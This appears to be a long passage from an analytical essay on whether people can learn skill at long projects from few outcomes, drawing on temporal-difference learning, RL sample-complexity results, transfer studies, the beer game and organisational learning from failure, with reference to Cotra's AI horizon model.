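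Chief executives are even harder to study this way. Most have only one term, and the few who get a second were chosen by a board that presumably liked the first. Comparing their two terms would repeat the mistake of following only the 500 who passed, and comparing them with newcomers would mix the effects of experience, selection and reputation. Kahneman and Klein, citing earlier work, attribute to luck many of the successes of leaders whom business books often praise for trusting their gut feelings.

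### What a flat career would mean

If a person's tenth project is no better than her first, either she could already do the work when she started or she never learned to do it. If she could already do it, the counting argument gets stronger, because her skill cannot have come from the complete outcomes of projects she had not yet run. If she never learned, there is no competence to explain. Comparing her with people who never trained for the work can distinguish the two cases.

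Tetlock's comparison with newspaper readers suggests that the experts had no useful skill at long-term political forecasting. Physicists, by contrast, must learn a great deal to publish even a first paper, since an untrained person could hardly write one that a physics journal would accept. The flat curve therefore suggests that they acquire most of their skill before or during that first paper.

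Even so, they did not necessarily acquire it on short tasks. First papers usually come out of a doctorate, which is itself a long project, and a supervisor has often chosen the problem and caught the worst mistakes. A scientist who gradually takes over this work may learn a great deal while the quality of her papers stays the same. Experience may also improve her judgement while her technical knowledge goes out of date, or encourage her to attempt harder problems. Citation counts would stay flat in all of these cases.

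Premise 2 is easiest to defend for nurses, firefighters and poker players, but they get quick results repeatedly, so premise 1 is false for them. In long-term political forecasting and stock picking, outcomes are slow or hard to predict, and experience seems to produce little or no skill. Founders probably gain a few percentage points at most from experience, and part of that gain may be due to reputation. For chief executives, there is hardly any way to tell whether experience helps.

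That leaves scientists as the best case for the argument, provided premise 2 claims only that they are competent by the time they run their own projects, not that running projects made them competent. The argument then depends mainly on what they learned as students and junior researchers, when they did thousands of short tasks but also worked on one or two long projects under someone else's direction. Whether forty outcomes are too few to learn from no longer matters much, since scientists show little sign of having improved with them.

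## What a learner gets from a project before its outcome is known

Halfway through a doctorate, a student has no complete outcomes of her own, but she is usually a better researcher than when she started. Premise 3 of the counting argument says that so few outcomes cannot account for the learning. This is hard to dispute if each project counts as one data point, but counting that way leaves out what she learns during the project.

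### Feedback inside a year-long project

Researchers get intermediate feedback from failed runs, surprising measurements, colleagues' objections and referees' reports. How often they get each kind depends on the field, but even rough guesses for laboratory work put the total far above forty.

| Signal | Assumed frequency | Total over forty one-year projects |
|---|---|---|
| Failed run | twice a week | about 4,000 |
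| Colleague's objection | once a week | about 2,000 |
| Surprising measurement | once a month | 480 |
| Referee's report | three per project | 120 |
| Complete outcome | one per project | 40 |

A researcher's most frequent feedback concerns the narrowest questions. A failed run may show that bacteria got into a sample, but not whether the project was worth doing. A referee's report may address that, but it arrives after she has made nearly all her decisions. A surprising measurement is less common than a failed run but can matter much more, because it may overturn her hypothesis while she still has months to change course.

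### A project with five stages

Suppose a project has five stages: choosing a question, designing the study, collecting data, analysing them, and getting another laboratory to confirm the result. The project succeeds only if every stage does. Each stage has an 87% chance of success, independent of the others, so the project has about a 50% chance (0.87⁵).

The researcher is considering a new way of collecting data that would raise that stage's success rate from 0.87 to 0.95. The project's chance of success would then be 0.87⁴ × 0.95, or about 54.4%. Improving the stage by eight percentage points would improve the project's chance by only 4.6 points.

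The same standard as in the pilot-study example gives the number of observations she needs under each policy:

n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates under the two policies. n is about 1,900 projects if she looks only at final results, and about 200 if she can see whether data collection succeeded. The wider gap between the two rates reduces n by a factor of about three. Lower noise reduces it by another factor of about three, since a stage that nearly always succeeds is more predictable than a project that succeeds half the time.

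Comparing the two policies still takes 400 observations, 200 under each, and her career contains forty projects. If data collection gives her one pass or fail per project, answering this question would take ten careers, so stage results alone are not enough. She would need about ten separate results from data collection in every project, and somewhat more in practice, because runs in the same project aren't fully independent when they share equipment and mistakes.

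This is realistic for data collection. If she judges a hundred separate runs a year, she can compare the two methods in about four years. It isn't realistic for choosing a question, which she does about once per project. If a failure ends the project, she also observes later stages less often. Only 57% of projects would reach confirmation by another laboratory, so observing that stage 200 times would take about 350 projects.

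The example also assumes that a failure at any stage is final. In real projects, later work can rescue a bad start or ruin a good one, so early decisions are harder to judge from the result. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, analyses this problem mathematically for factories, supply chains and AI reasoning, assuming that each later step preserves at most a fraction η of the statistical difference that a good or bad early step makes. The number of final results needed to judge a step then grows at least as fast as (1/η)^d, where d is the number of steps between it and the end.

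With n final results, the greatest distance from the end at which a learner can judge a step is roughly:

d = ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

Δ² measures how much difference a step makes when it is taken. In one of Emadi's examples, with Δ² at 0.1 and η at 0.9, a million results are enough to judge steps up to 110 from the end. With forty results, the same formula gives 13 steps, or only four if η is 0.7. These are best cases, because the formula is a limit on what any learner could do.

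An intermediate check resets the distance to zero, and Emadi proves that evenly spaced checks are best if every step blurs the signal equally. A weekly meeting with a supervisor might work this way for a student, provided the supervisor can tell good work from bad. Extra attempts in parallel help much less. If their results have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, any number of them is worth at most two independent attempts.

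### How a late result can improve early judgements

Many stages have no obvious pass or fail, but a researcher with a value function can still judge whether her project looks more promising after a decision than before it. In the simplest case, the value function, written V(state), gives her estimate of the probability that the project will succeed from a given situation, or state.

Temporal-difference learning is a method for acquiring such estimates from experience. Arthur Samuel used the basic idea in a checkers program in the 1950s. After each step, the learner compares what she now expects with what she expected a moment ago:

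error = reward + γ × V(next state) − V(state)

The reward is what that step earned, which in a research project is usually nothing until the end. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The learner then adds a fraction of the error to V(state), so a step into a better situation than she expected raises the value she assigns to the situation she came from.

Take a project that passes through a good pilot, clean data and a finished draft, and earns a reward of 1 if a journal accepts the paper. Set γ to 1, start every value at zero and correct half of each error. If the first three projects all succeed, the values change like this:

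| | Good pilot | Clean data | Finished draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any project | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first success | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After the second | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| After the third | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

In the first project, the steps from a good pilot to clean data and from clean data to a draft each have an error of 0 + 0 − 0, so the researcher learns nothing from them. Acceptance then produces an error of 1, and the value of a finished draft rises to 0.5. In the second project, the step from clean data to a draft has an error of 0.5 before any journal has seen the paper, and the value of clean data rises to 0.25. By the end of the third, the value of a good pilot has also risen above 0.

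Suppose that after many more projects, including some failures, she values a good pilot at 0.6 and messy data at 0.2. In her next project she gets a good pilot, skips a calibration and ends up with messy data. The error is 0.2 − 0.6, or −0.4. She can blame the skipped calibration that same week, months before she hears from a journal, because she is using values she learned from the outcomes of earlier projects.

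Credit moves back only one situation per project under this rule. If a project had 200 situations, the first would receive no credit until the 200th success. The researcher can speed this up by reviewing each finished project from end to beginning. This carries some credit back to the first situation in one pass, but it also credits steps that contributed nothing.

*From T-Mazes to Labyrinths* (Denrell, Fang and Levinthal, 2004) simulated organisations learning long sequences of actions this way. The task was to turn a row of ten zeros and ones into ten ones, changing at most one digit per move. The learners did not know the goal and earned a reward only by reaching it. Each attempt started from a random one of the 1,024 possible rows. Each learner kept a value for every move from every row, initially zero, and always chose the move with the highest value, breaking ties at random.

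The team ran 1,000 of these simulations, each with 100 attempts. On the first attempt, the learners moved at random and took more than 1,000 moves on average. By the hundredth, those using temporal-difference learning needed about 22 moves. Those that credited a move only if it earned the reward directly needed about 192, because they had learned the right move only for positions one digit away from the goal. Much of the benefit appeared between the fifth and twentieth attempts, well within a career of forty projects.

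But the simulated goal stayed in the same place for all 100 attempts, whereas a researcher who has solved a problem has to find another one. Denrell and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out changing environments. The values a researcher learns on one project are useful on another only if she recognises what the projects have in common, such as messy data, which is a form of transfer. The simulated learners also acquired accurate values for steps near the goal long before they did for earlier steps. If people learn in the same way, a researcher will be able to judge a finished draft years before she can judge a research question.

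### Whether constant updating means a short horizon

In an online exchange about Cotra's report, one participant suggested that people have a horizon of about a second because the brain is constantly updating. He allowed that evolution might have made this possible, but thought a horizon that short might be all anyone needs. The other called this a type error, because he thought horizon length describes a task and has nothing to do with how often the learner's brain changes.

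The first participant replied by quoting Cotra's definition, which refers to changes in the model and so seemed to him to describe training. The other agreed that the wording supported this reading, but still thought the task was what mattered. He argued that a forecaster should expect AI to summarise text at human level before it can do a personal assistant's job, and that horizon length was the only quantity in Cotra's model that could reflect this difference. Both agreed that a model could train mostly on short tasks and partly on long ones, and so have a short horizon on average.

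The three successful projects show why frequent updates don't by themselves imply a short horizon. During the first, the researcher applied the rule three times, but two of those updates changed nothing because she did not yet know what a good pilot or clean data was worth. An accurate value function might let her tell within seconds whether a change in her habits was an improvement, but without one she has to wait for the result, however often her brain updates. Anyone who claims that people have a one-second horizon therefore has to explain how people acquired accurate values.

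### Whether longer tasks need more attempts

Theorists have studied how the number of complete attempts a learner needs depends on L, the number of steps in the task. (In the papers this is H, but H already stands for effective horizon length in this report.) At each step the learner is in one of S situations, knows which one, and chooses among A actions. It must find a way of acting whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible.

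*Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Brunskill, 2015) proved that some tasks require a number of attempts proportional to SAL²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper's own method needs S times as many. A 2026 survey, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, reports that the number grows with task length as L³ in its standard setting. If these formulas applied directly to careers, a task a hundred times as long would need ten thousand times as many attempts under L², or a million times as many under L³, and premise 3 would look very strong.

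Much of this growth comes from how the formulas scale reward, however. They allow a reward of up to 1 at every step, so a task with 1,000 steps can earn 1,000 in total, while ε stays the same. The learner therefore has to come far closer to perfection on a long task than on a short one. Zanette and Brunskill (2019) observe in *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge* that L disappears from Dann and Brunskill's lower bound if the total reward is at most 1 regardless of the task's length. Under the same limit, one of the survey's three factors of L remains.

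In *Open Problem* (2018), Jiang and Agarwal asked whether a project's length, L, still matters when the whole reward can arrive in a single step, as it does when a project is rewarded only at the end. They conjectured that the number of attempts needed would grow as a power of L. Other theorists refuted this in 2020 with a method that needs a number of attempts proportional to the cube of the logarithm of L, which grows far more slowly. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) gave a method whose number of attempts doesn't depend on L but grows exponentially with the number of situations, S. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2022) reduced that exponential growth to S⁹.

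The latest result, by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, leads to a number of attempts proportional to:

SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε

The formula again leaves out logarithmic factors, but none of them contains L. For small enough ε, the first term dominates, and it is the same as for a single-step task.

These theorems weaken the case that length by itself makes projects hard to learn. But they rely on assumptions that research projects don't meet, above all that the situations are few enough to list and that the learner always sees which one it is in. Zhou and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also assume that the learner knows the reward for each situation in advance and that the rules stay the same at every step. If the rules can change between steps, the learner has L times as much to find out and needs about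 L times as many attempts. A research project is probably closer to this case, because choosing a question and analysing data have so little in common.

Even under the favourable assumptions, forty attempts are far too few. Suppose five yes-or-no facts describe a project completely, which makes 32 situations, and the researcher has three options in each. With ε at 0.1, SA/ε² is 9,600, and ignoring constants, the hardest tasks of this size need that many attempts even if each has only one step. The other term is about 3 × 10¹⁴, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful here. Premise 3 therefore seems right for a learner that starts with no knowledge and keeps a separate estimate for every situation, but the length of the projects is not the main reason.

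The theorems are also about the number of attempts, and a long attempt still takes longer than a short one. Cotra's formula includes that extra time but doesn't add attempts for longer tasks. Because her estimate already omits the kind of penalty that the theorists removed, their results are no reason to lower it.

In all these theorems, the learner observes every step. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), by Jia and colleagues, compares feedback on every step with feedback only on the total. According to *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), they conclude that the difference is at most a power of the task's length if the learner's past records include enough of the situations that matter. For learning from fixed records, the 2026 paper gives a penalty of one extra factor of length for seeing only the total. Emadi gets an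 exponential penalty because his long processes do not meet the condition on past records.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that gathers its own experience. For a broad range of tasks, they give a method that learns from total rewards alone, using a number of attempts that grows as L³, where L is the number of steps. They also construct a two-step task in which learning from totals takes a number of attempts exponential in d, the number of features that determine the reward. With feedback on each step, known methods need a number proportional to d². Credit assignment can therefore be much harder in a two-step task than in a far longer one, depending on how the steps' rewards combine.

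### When the early signal misleads

Denrell and colleagues retell Herbert Simon's example of a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who can test only complete combinations has 100¹⁰ possibilities to search. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at the right setting, he needs about 500 tries. But if one dial clicks at the wrong setting, the safe will stay locked with the other nine dials set correctly, and nothing will show him which dial is wrong.

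The same can happen in the five-stage project. Suppose the researcher starts removing awkward data points before each analysis. The chance that the analysis gives a clear result rises from 87% to 95%, but the chance that another laboratory confirms the result falls from 87% to 75%. The project's overall chance of success falls from about 50% to 47%.

If she judges the habit by how the analysis turns out, she will conclude that it helps after about 200 observations under each policy. She would need about 4,600 projects under each to learn from final results that it hurts, so she would learn the wrong lesson more than twenty times as fast as the right one. Tracking the confirmation stage separately would reduce the 4,600 to about 160, but she would also have to suspect that failures there were related to how she analysed the data.

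Temporal-difference learning can spread such a mistake through the value function. If the researcher overvalues a clear result, she will also learn to overvalue whatever usually leads to one, such as a small sample or a flexible method. Only complete outcomes, or feedback from someone with better judgement, can correct her.

Learners can also go wrong by crediting too many moves. Denrell and colleagues tried crediting the last 30 moves before each success instead of only the last one. The learners that credited 30 moves improved faster over the first few attempts, but then levelled off and ended up slower than those that credited one. They had first succeeded after a long random walk, and had learned to repeat parts of it.

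Trying an option that looks worse can expose mistakes like these. *Near-Term Liability of Exploitation* (Fang and Levinthal, 2009) found that in problems with several stages, a learner that keeps acting on its current beliefs can do worse than one that explores, because those beliefs may cover only part of the problem. The simulated learners had 100 attempts at the same task, so wasting one mattered little. A researcher who deliberately tries what looks like the worse option may spend a year on it.

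## How far practice on short tasks carries over to long ones in people

A researcher can learn a great deal from feedback during a long project, but only by running one. Premise 4 of the counting argument is instead that people learn most of the skill on short tasks and that it then transfers to long projects.

People who say that practice on short tasks carries over to long ones may mean different things. The most modest claim is that a long project consists of short tasks, so anyone who has practised those tasks will do most of the project well. A bolder claim is that practising the parts also teaches people which parts to choose and what order to do them in. A third is that people pick up general habits on short tasks, such as planning, taking notes and checking their work, and then use them on work of any length.

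### What each kind of skill is worth

A simple model shows how these skills combine. Suppose a project has n short steps, and the researcher gets each one wrong with probability e. She notices and repairs a share c of her mistakes, and any mistake she misses ruins the project. Her plan, meaning her choice of question and steps, is sound with probability q. Then:

chance of success = q × (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

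A person's skill at individual steps determines e, their skill at choosing and ordering those steps determines q, and their habit of checking determines c. Say a beginner gets 5% of steps wrong, has a sound plan half the time, and never checks.

| | Success on a 5-step task | Success on a 50-step project |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 39% | 4% |
| Beginner whose plans are always sound | 77% | 8% |
| Beginner who gets only 1% of steps wrong | 48% | 30% |
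| Beginner who catches 80% of her mistakes | 48% | 30% |
| 1% of steps wrong, 80% of mistakes caught | 50% | 45% |
| The same, with plans that are always sound | 99% | 90% |

On the long project, the beginner gains far more from making fewer mistakes, or from catching them, than from planning better. Once she rarely misses a mistake, she gains more from better planning, because no amount of practice on the parts will get her above 50% without it. Premise 4 could therefore be right about how people become competent but wrong about how they then become excellent.

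The beginner can also learn faster from short tasks that checking helps. By the standard used in the pilot-study example, she would need about 28 fifty-step projects under each policy to learn this from final results. If she can see whether each step went right, she needs only about 280 steps under each, or fewer than six projects' worth. But observing more steps won't show her whether her plans are sound.

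In an online discussion about AI and long tasks, one participant asked whether splitting a project into parts is really a short task, since a manager can do it fairly quickly. The work is short, but the manager may not find out for months whether the split was good. For the same reason, choosing a research question counts as a long-horizon task even if it takes only an afternoon.

### Experiments on transfer

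Psychologists have argued for a century about how readily people transfer what they learn. Detterman (1993) argued that people don't apply what they learn in one situation to another. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* reports that other researchers think transfer is everywhere if you know where to look.

How far practice on short tasks carries over to long ones depends a good deal on how different the tasks are. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, distinguish near transfer, between closely related subjects such as algebra and geometry, from far transfer, between subjects with little in common, such as algebra and Chinese.

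Gobet and Sala combined 14 meta-analyses covering 21,968 participants who had trained with memory exercises, video games, music, chess or games that involve physical exercise. They got better at tasks similar to the ones they had practised. On unrelated tasks, they scored on average 0.12 standard deviations above people who had not trained, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

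Even this small advantage disappeared when Gobet and Sala corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results and counted only experiments in which the comparison group also did some activity, so that both groups had reason to expect an improvement. The average effect on unrelated tasks was then 0.00. Gobet and Sala also found no real differences between the kinds of training, although only three of the chess samples came from such experiments.

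*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), an earlier paper by the same two psychologists, examined chess and music lessons for children. The lessons seemed to have small to moderate benefits, but the benefits were smaller in better experiments. Chess masters and expert musicians are more intelligent than average, which had led some researchers to think that chess and music make children cleverer. The same pattern could arise if cleverer children are more likely to become experts.

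Training in executive functions, the abilities people use to control their attention and actions, comes closest to training in general habits of work. *Training Willpower* covers 16 meta-analyses of such programmes. Ten found an improvement on untrained tasks that rely on the same ability, but only four found one on less closely related outcomes, such as schoolwork. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* reaches a similarly negative conclusion about general mental training for athletes.

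These results are strong evidence against the idea that exercising memory or attention on short tasks makes people better at everything, including long projects. They are weaker evidence about whether habits carry over. A researcher doesn't need a better memory to keep a notebook, which makes up for the limits of her memory. Planning and checking are also techniques she can decide to use, whereas the training programmes tried to improve underlying abilities.

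The experiments also don't test the case that matters most for premise 4, in which the subject stays the same and the task gets longer. Transfer from an afternoon's chemistry experiment to a three-year chemistry project looks near because the subject is the same, but the project may be a thousand times as long. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) describes nine dimensions along which two tasks can differ, including the field of knowledge, the physical and social setting, and the demands on memory, but task length is not among them.

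That paper calls a single average effect for far transfer misguided, because the evidence for transfer is substantial under some conditions and researchers have never tested other conditions. Gobet and Sala partly answer this objection. They checked whether the effect differed between kinds of training and found that it did not. But all the programmes they compared aimed to improve general mental ability, and none taught people to do research.

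The demands on memory may explain why people sometimes fail to use a well-practised skill in a long project. A student usually meets an exercise on sample size at the end of a chapter on sample size, so she knows which method to use. In a project, she has to notice for herself that she needs to calculate the sample size. She has never practised noticing this, so she may think of it only after collecting the data.

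Music is a better example of short practice improving a longer performance. The psychologist Anders Ericsson and his colleagues argued in 1993 that much of expert performers' skill comes from deliberate practice, repeated work on particular weaknesses. A violinist plays one difficult passage again and again so that she can play the whole concerto. But the composer has already chosen the notes and their order, so in the model q is 100% and only mistakes matter.

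Unlike musicians playing from a score, researchers and executives have to choose what to do next. A 2014 meta-analysis by Brooke Macnamara and colleagues found that deliberate practice accounted for much more of the variation in people's performance in games, music and sport than in education or the professions. This is what you would expect if practising the parts of a task helps less when people also have to choose the parts. It may also be because professionals' performance is much harder to measure, or because it is much harder to tell which of their working hours count as practice.

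### When a good short-term rule fails over a longer delay

Practice on short tasks can also teach a rule that does harm on longer ones. For example, suppose a shopkeeper sells 4 cases of beer a week and likes to end each week with 12 in stock. Each week she orders the number of cases customers asked for, plus or minus the number needed to bring her stock back to 12. In week 1, demand rises to 8 cases a week and stays there.

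If each order arrives the following week, her rule works perfectly. She ends week 1 with 8 cases, orders 12, and is back to 12 by the end of week 2. If deliveries take three weeks, the same rule produces swings that get larger:

| End of week | Stock with one-week deliveries | Stock with three-week deliveries, same rule | Stock with three-week deliveries, counting beer on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
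| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | 0 | 12 short of target, but recovering: 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| 7 | 12 | 32 | 12 |
| 13 | 12 | 4 owed to customers | 12 |
| 17 | 12 | 40 | 12 |

She mistakenly orders the same missing beer several times. By week 3 her shelves are empty, so she orders 20 more cases, although 28 are already on the way. She could have avoided the swings by ordering 20 cases in week 1 and 8 every week after that. But years of one-week deliveries would not have taught her to keep track of outstanding orders, because each order had always arrived before she placed the next.

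In 1989, John Sterman, who studies how people manage complex systems, published a well-known experiment using the beer distribution game. Players run the stages of a supply chain from the brewery to the shop. Each week, they have the simple task of filling the orders that come in and deciding how much to order. Players tend to pay too little attention to beer they have ordered but not received, so a modest change in demand leads to shortages followed by gluts.

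Ernst Diehl and Sterman followed this up in 1995 with a simpler stock-control task with a delay they could vary. As the delay grew, people fell further short of the best possible result, even with practice. Repeating a short task with feedback did not reliably teach them how the effects of their decisions would add up.

People who manage stock for a living have years to learn what players must learn in a few sessions, so the game probably exaggerates the problem. The remedy is also simple, because the shopkeeper only has to write down what she has ordered. A colleague could explain this in a minute, but she might take a long time to work it out from the state of her shelves.

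### What a short task leaves out

The shopkeeper could have discovered the delay from a few weeks of records, but other influences on a project take much longer to appear. According to the opening post of the LessWrong discussion about surprises in long plans, an AI system trained on episodes of a fixed length will have difficulty predicting anything that takes much longer. From fifteen-second episodes it could learn how objects push each other around, but probably not how people organise politically over many years.

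The post acknowledged that some long events are just short ones joined end to end. For example, if you know that passengers move with a train from one moment to the next, you can work out where they will be in three hours. The difficulty comes from factors that hardly change during an episode but change a lot over a long period.

This difficulty can be large. Suppose a laboratory instrument's readings drift upward by 0.1% a day, and each reading has a random error of about 1%. A researcher who takes one reading now and another after 200 days will see a difference of about 20%, far too large to be due to chance. If she has only one day, she needs about 1,570 readings at the start and as many again at the end to detect the drift by the standard of the pilot-study example. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the time available, so in half a day she would need four times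 as many. A short task can in principle teach her about a slow change, but it soon becomes very inefficient as the time gets shorter.

Another participant replied that short episodes contain plenty of evidence about long periods, because other people's plans affect what happens in them. You can't predict how a man will respond to an offer in the next seven minutes without knowing that he hates his job and means to leave within three months. You can also infer from a building that whoever put it up expected to use it for years. Anyone who wants to do well in the next fifteen minutes therefore has some reason to learn how the world works over much longer periods.

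The participant who replied conceded that learning this way would be hard and that longer episodes would be very useful. He also accepted that understanding someone else's long plan is different from making one. The original poster still thought that short episodes teach only what varies enough within them, though he suspected the two might not really disagree.

A new laboratory assistant is in much the same position. After one afternoon, she may have worked out from the freezer labels that her colleagues collected samples three years ago for an analysis they have not yet done. She has learned something about how people plan a long project, but neither she nor her colleagues know yet whether the plan was a good one.

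She also has an advantage over a learner whose episodes are separate, because she can compare readings from different afternoons, such as one from January and one from June. If she spent a few minutes each day taking a reading and recording it in a notebook, she would detect the instrument's drift within weeks. People who seem to learn about long projects from short tasks may be learning partly from the connections between those tasks, which a learner that starts afresh each time would miss.

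### Whether people need earlier projects of the same length

The most direct test of premise 4 would be to give a year-long project to someone who had only ever done short ones. In an online discussion of how AI and human abilities differ, one participant predicted that people trained only on a wide variety of hard school projects, each taking about eight hours, would probably succeed. He thought they would struggle at first but work out how to do the project from the feedback they got along the way.

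Another participant disagreed. He argued, as in the reply to premise 3, that good researchers have usually done a few projects of similar length, and that a few were enough because people learn quickly in general. He had taught philosophy to college students who had written only three-paragraph essays, and he thought they struggled partly because they lacked experience with long, serious writing.

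The first participant accepted part of this but still thought that people can often take on a larger task than any they have done before by adapting as they go. By the end of the exchange, they agreed that people can keep learning during a long task, and can do so more than current AI systems can.

Neither cited an experiment, and the philosophy students are weak evidence. Their long essays may have been poor because they had never written one before, but they were also new to philosophy, so their short essays might have been poor too. A better test would compare two groups of equal ability with the same total hours of practice in the same field. One group would do only day-long tasks, while the other would spend some of those hours on two or three longer projects. Both groups would then run a year-long project without a supervisor.

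If the group with only short practice did just as well, that still would not prove premise 4, because someone who adapts as she goes is also learning from the long project. By October she has more than short tasks to draw on. To find out what she brought from them, the experimenters would have to look at her decisions in the first few weeks, before the project had taught her much.

*Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario, falls between these positions. By adulthood, people have done a great many very short tasks, such as taking a step without falling over, but they have also written term papers, finished video games, kept up hobbies and built relationships. The group thinks this mixture gives people enough experience of complex tasks to develop the skills they need, with help from evolution and from their ability to learn from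 few examples.

According to the AI Futures Project, people then handle very long projects by dividing them into smaller goals. Its example is Mark Zuckerberg, who over twenty years turned Facebook from a dormitory project into a global company. He programmed the site, raised money and hired people one stage at a time, with at most a vague idea of where it was leading, and regrouped when something went wrong. He needed these particular skills and the general ability to learn new skills, combine them and know which to use, rather than a single skill of planning twenty years ahead.

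On this view, the same proportional increase in task length requires fewer new skills when tasks are already long. The group expects people or machines to need more new skills to go from one second to one day than from one year to 100,000 years, although both are increases of roughly 100,000 times. The shopkeeper's case is a reason to doubt this, since she needed a new skill just to go from one-week to three-week deliveries. Zuckerberg's career is also a single case, and it is well known because it succeeded. Plenty of founders whose companies failed presumably worked one stage at a time too.

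The point about mixed lengths is more convincing, because it means people can carry skills over in much smaller steps. A year's work is about 2,000 times as long as an hour's exercise. But if a student goes from an exercise to a day's essay, then to a week's assignment, a two-month dissertation and finally a year-long project, each task is at most about eight times as long as the one before. At each stage she can reuse most of what she knows and find out what no longer works, such as relying on memory instead of notes. She still needs examples at each length, though perhaps only two or three, and the last few are themselves long projects.

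## Learning from other people's completed projects

A student who works her way up from afternoon exercises to a year-long project usually has a supervisor, textbooks, and colleagues who talk about experiments that went wrong. Through them she learns from projects she had no part in. Psychologists call this vicarious learning. If she reads about or discusses two finished projects a week, she will know of about 500 outcomes after a five-year doctorate and about 4,000 after a forty-year career.

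These outcomes are a problem for premise 4 of the counting argument, that skill at long projects comes from learning on short tasks. Even if the researcher's own forty results are far too few to learn from, as premise 3 claims, she may have learned most of what she knows from the complete outcomes of other people's projects.

Pooling results also makes learning much faster. If 780 researchers each ran one project, they could answer the question about pilot studies in a year, while she would need nearly twenty careers to answer it alone. A textbook could then give the answer in a sentence. The researchers would have to compare projects that were otherwise similar, though, because people who choose to run pilot studies may also be more careful in other ways.

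### How a mentor passes on old outcomes

A mentor who has watched many projects end has probably acquired a value function, and his student can use it. Suppose he puts her chance of success at 40% when she chooses her topic and 60% after a good pilot. She then skips a calibration and gets messy data, so he lowers his estimate to 20%. He raises it to 55% when she repeats the measurements, and to 100% when a journal accepts the paper. If he praises or criticises each step in proportion to the change in his estimate, her feedback corresponds to +20, −40, +35 and +45 points.

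These add up to 60 points, the difference between her actual result (100%) and his first estimate (40%). This holds for any project, because every estimate in between is added once and subtracted once. A student who tries to please this mentor every week is therefore also trying to make the project succeed. She hears about the skipped calibration within days, even on her first project, whereas a researcher working alone would need many finished projects to learn how much messy data harms a project. If the mentor has the wrong values, she will learn those just as quickly.

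The student learns from quick feedback on short pieces of work, but her skill at long projects doesn't transfer from short tasks alone. It also depends on her mentor's estimates, which are useful only because he, or someone who taught him, saw how projects like hers turned out. If nobody had ever finished such a project, he would be guessing, and she would learn his guesses.

People can even pass on lessons from long outcomes that none of them understood. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives an example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Bitter manioc, a root that many people in the Amazon eat, releases cyanide. Tukanoan women in Colombia scrape, grate and wash it, separate the fibre and starch from the liquid, and leave the solids for a couple of days before baking them. A cook who only boiled the root would remove the bitter taste and avoid immediate illness, so she would see no reason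 to do more. Chronic poisoning takes years to appear and is very hard to connect with a recipe. Portuguese traders took manioc to Africa without the recipe, and chronic cyanide poisoning was still a problem there centuries later.

Henrich explains such practices by cultural accumulation. People copy those who seem to be doing well, often without knowing which of their habits matter, and useful changes build up over generations. No individual has to solve the credit assignment problem, because families with better recipes stay healthier and others imitate them. But this takes many families and a very long time. Nobody recorded how the manioc recipe developed, so Henrich has to infer its history.

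Modern organisations also preserve lessons that their members may not be able to explain. Levitt and March (1988) observe that people in organisations mostly match procedures to situations instead of calculating the consequences, and that these procedures come from interpretations of the past. A new engineer can follow a checklist without knowing which accident led to a particular item, and the checklist may come from outside her company. *No Firm Is an Island*, a paper on learning from failure, describes how bodies that deal with a whole population of organisations draw lessons from a serious failure and press the other organisations to adopt them to prevent future failures.

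### How much a rare event can teach

March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, considered how organisations learn from events that rarely happen. Organisations can experience an event more richly, by examining it in more detail and interpreting it in several ways. They can also simulate experience, which includes studying events that nearly happened and imagining how history might have gone differently. March and colleagues warn that these methods, as they observed them in use, do not guarantee valid knowledge or better performance.

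The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in early 2003 was only one failure, but it provided rich experience. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, investigators went through 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. The year before, the shuttle Atlantis had also lost a piece of foam insulation during launch, but it completed its mission and NASA hardly investigated. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) describes the same difficulty in aviation, where people can take a near-miss as a sign of danger or as proof that the system works.

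Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai looked for this kind of learning in a 2010 study of rocket launches. According to Winnipeg Agilist's *celebrate failure part 1* (2012), which quotes the study at length, the sample was 4,663 attempts to reach orbit by 36 organisations in nine countries, from Sputnik in 1957 to March 2004. Between 9% and 10% failed. Madsen and Desai found that organisations did better after their own failures and after other organisations' failures, but found no clear benefit from anyone's successes.

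Part of the reason may be that failures were rare. At these rates, learning that a launch failed provides about 3.4 bits of information, compared with about 0.14 for a success. Failures also lead to investigations. Madsen and Desai estimated that after a year, organisations retained 89% of what they had learned from a failure and 34% of what they had learned from a success. If knowledge from a failure kept fading at the same rate, half of it would be gone after about six years. The 34% means little, because Madsen and Desai could hardly detect any knowledge gained from successes.

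A more serious doubt about the main result concerns the statistical method. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, tested the usual method, which predicts each result from the numbers of earlier successes and failures. They list Madsen and Desai among those who used it. They simulated 1,000 attempts, each with the same 1% chance of failure, so there was nothing to learn. In one such simulation, each earlier failure still seemed to reduce the chance of another by about three percentage points.

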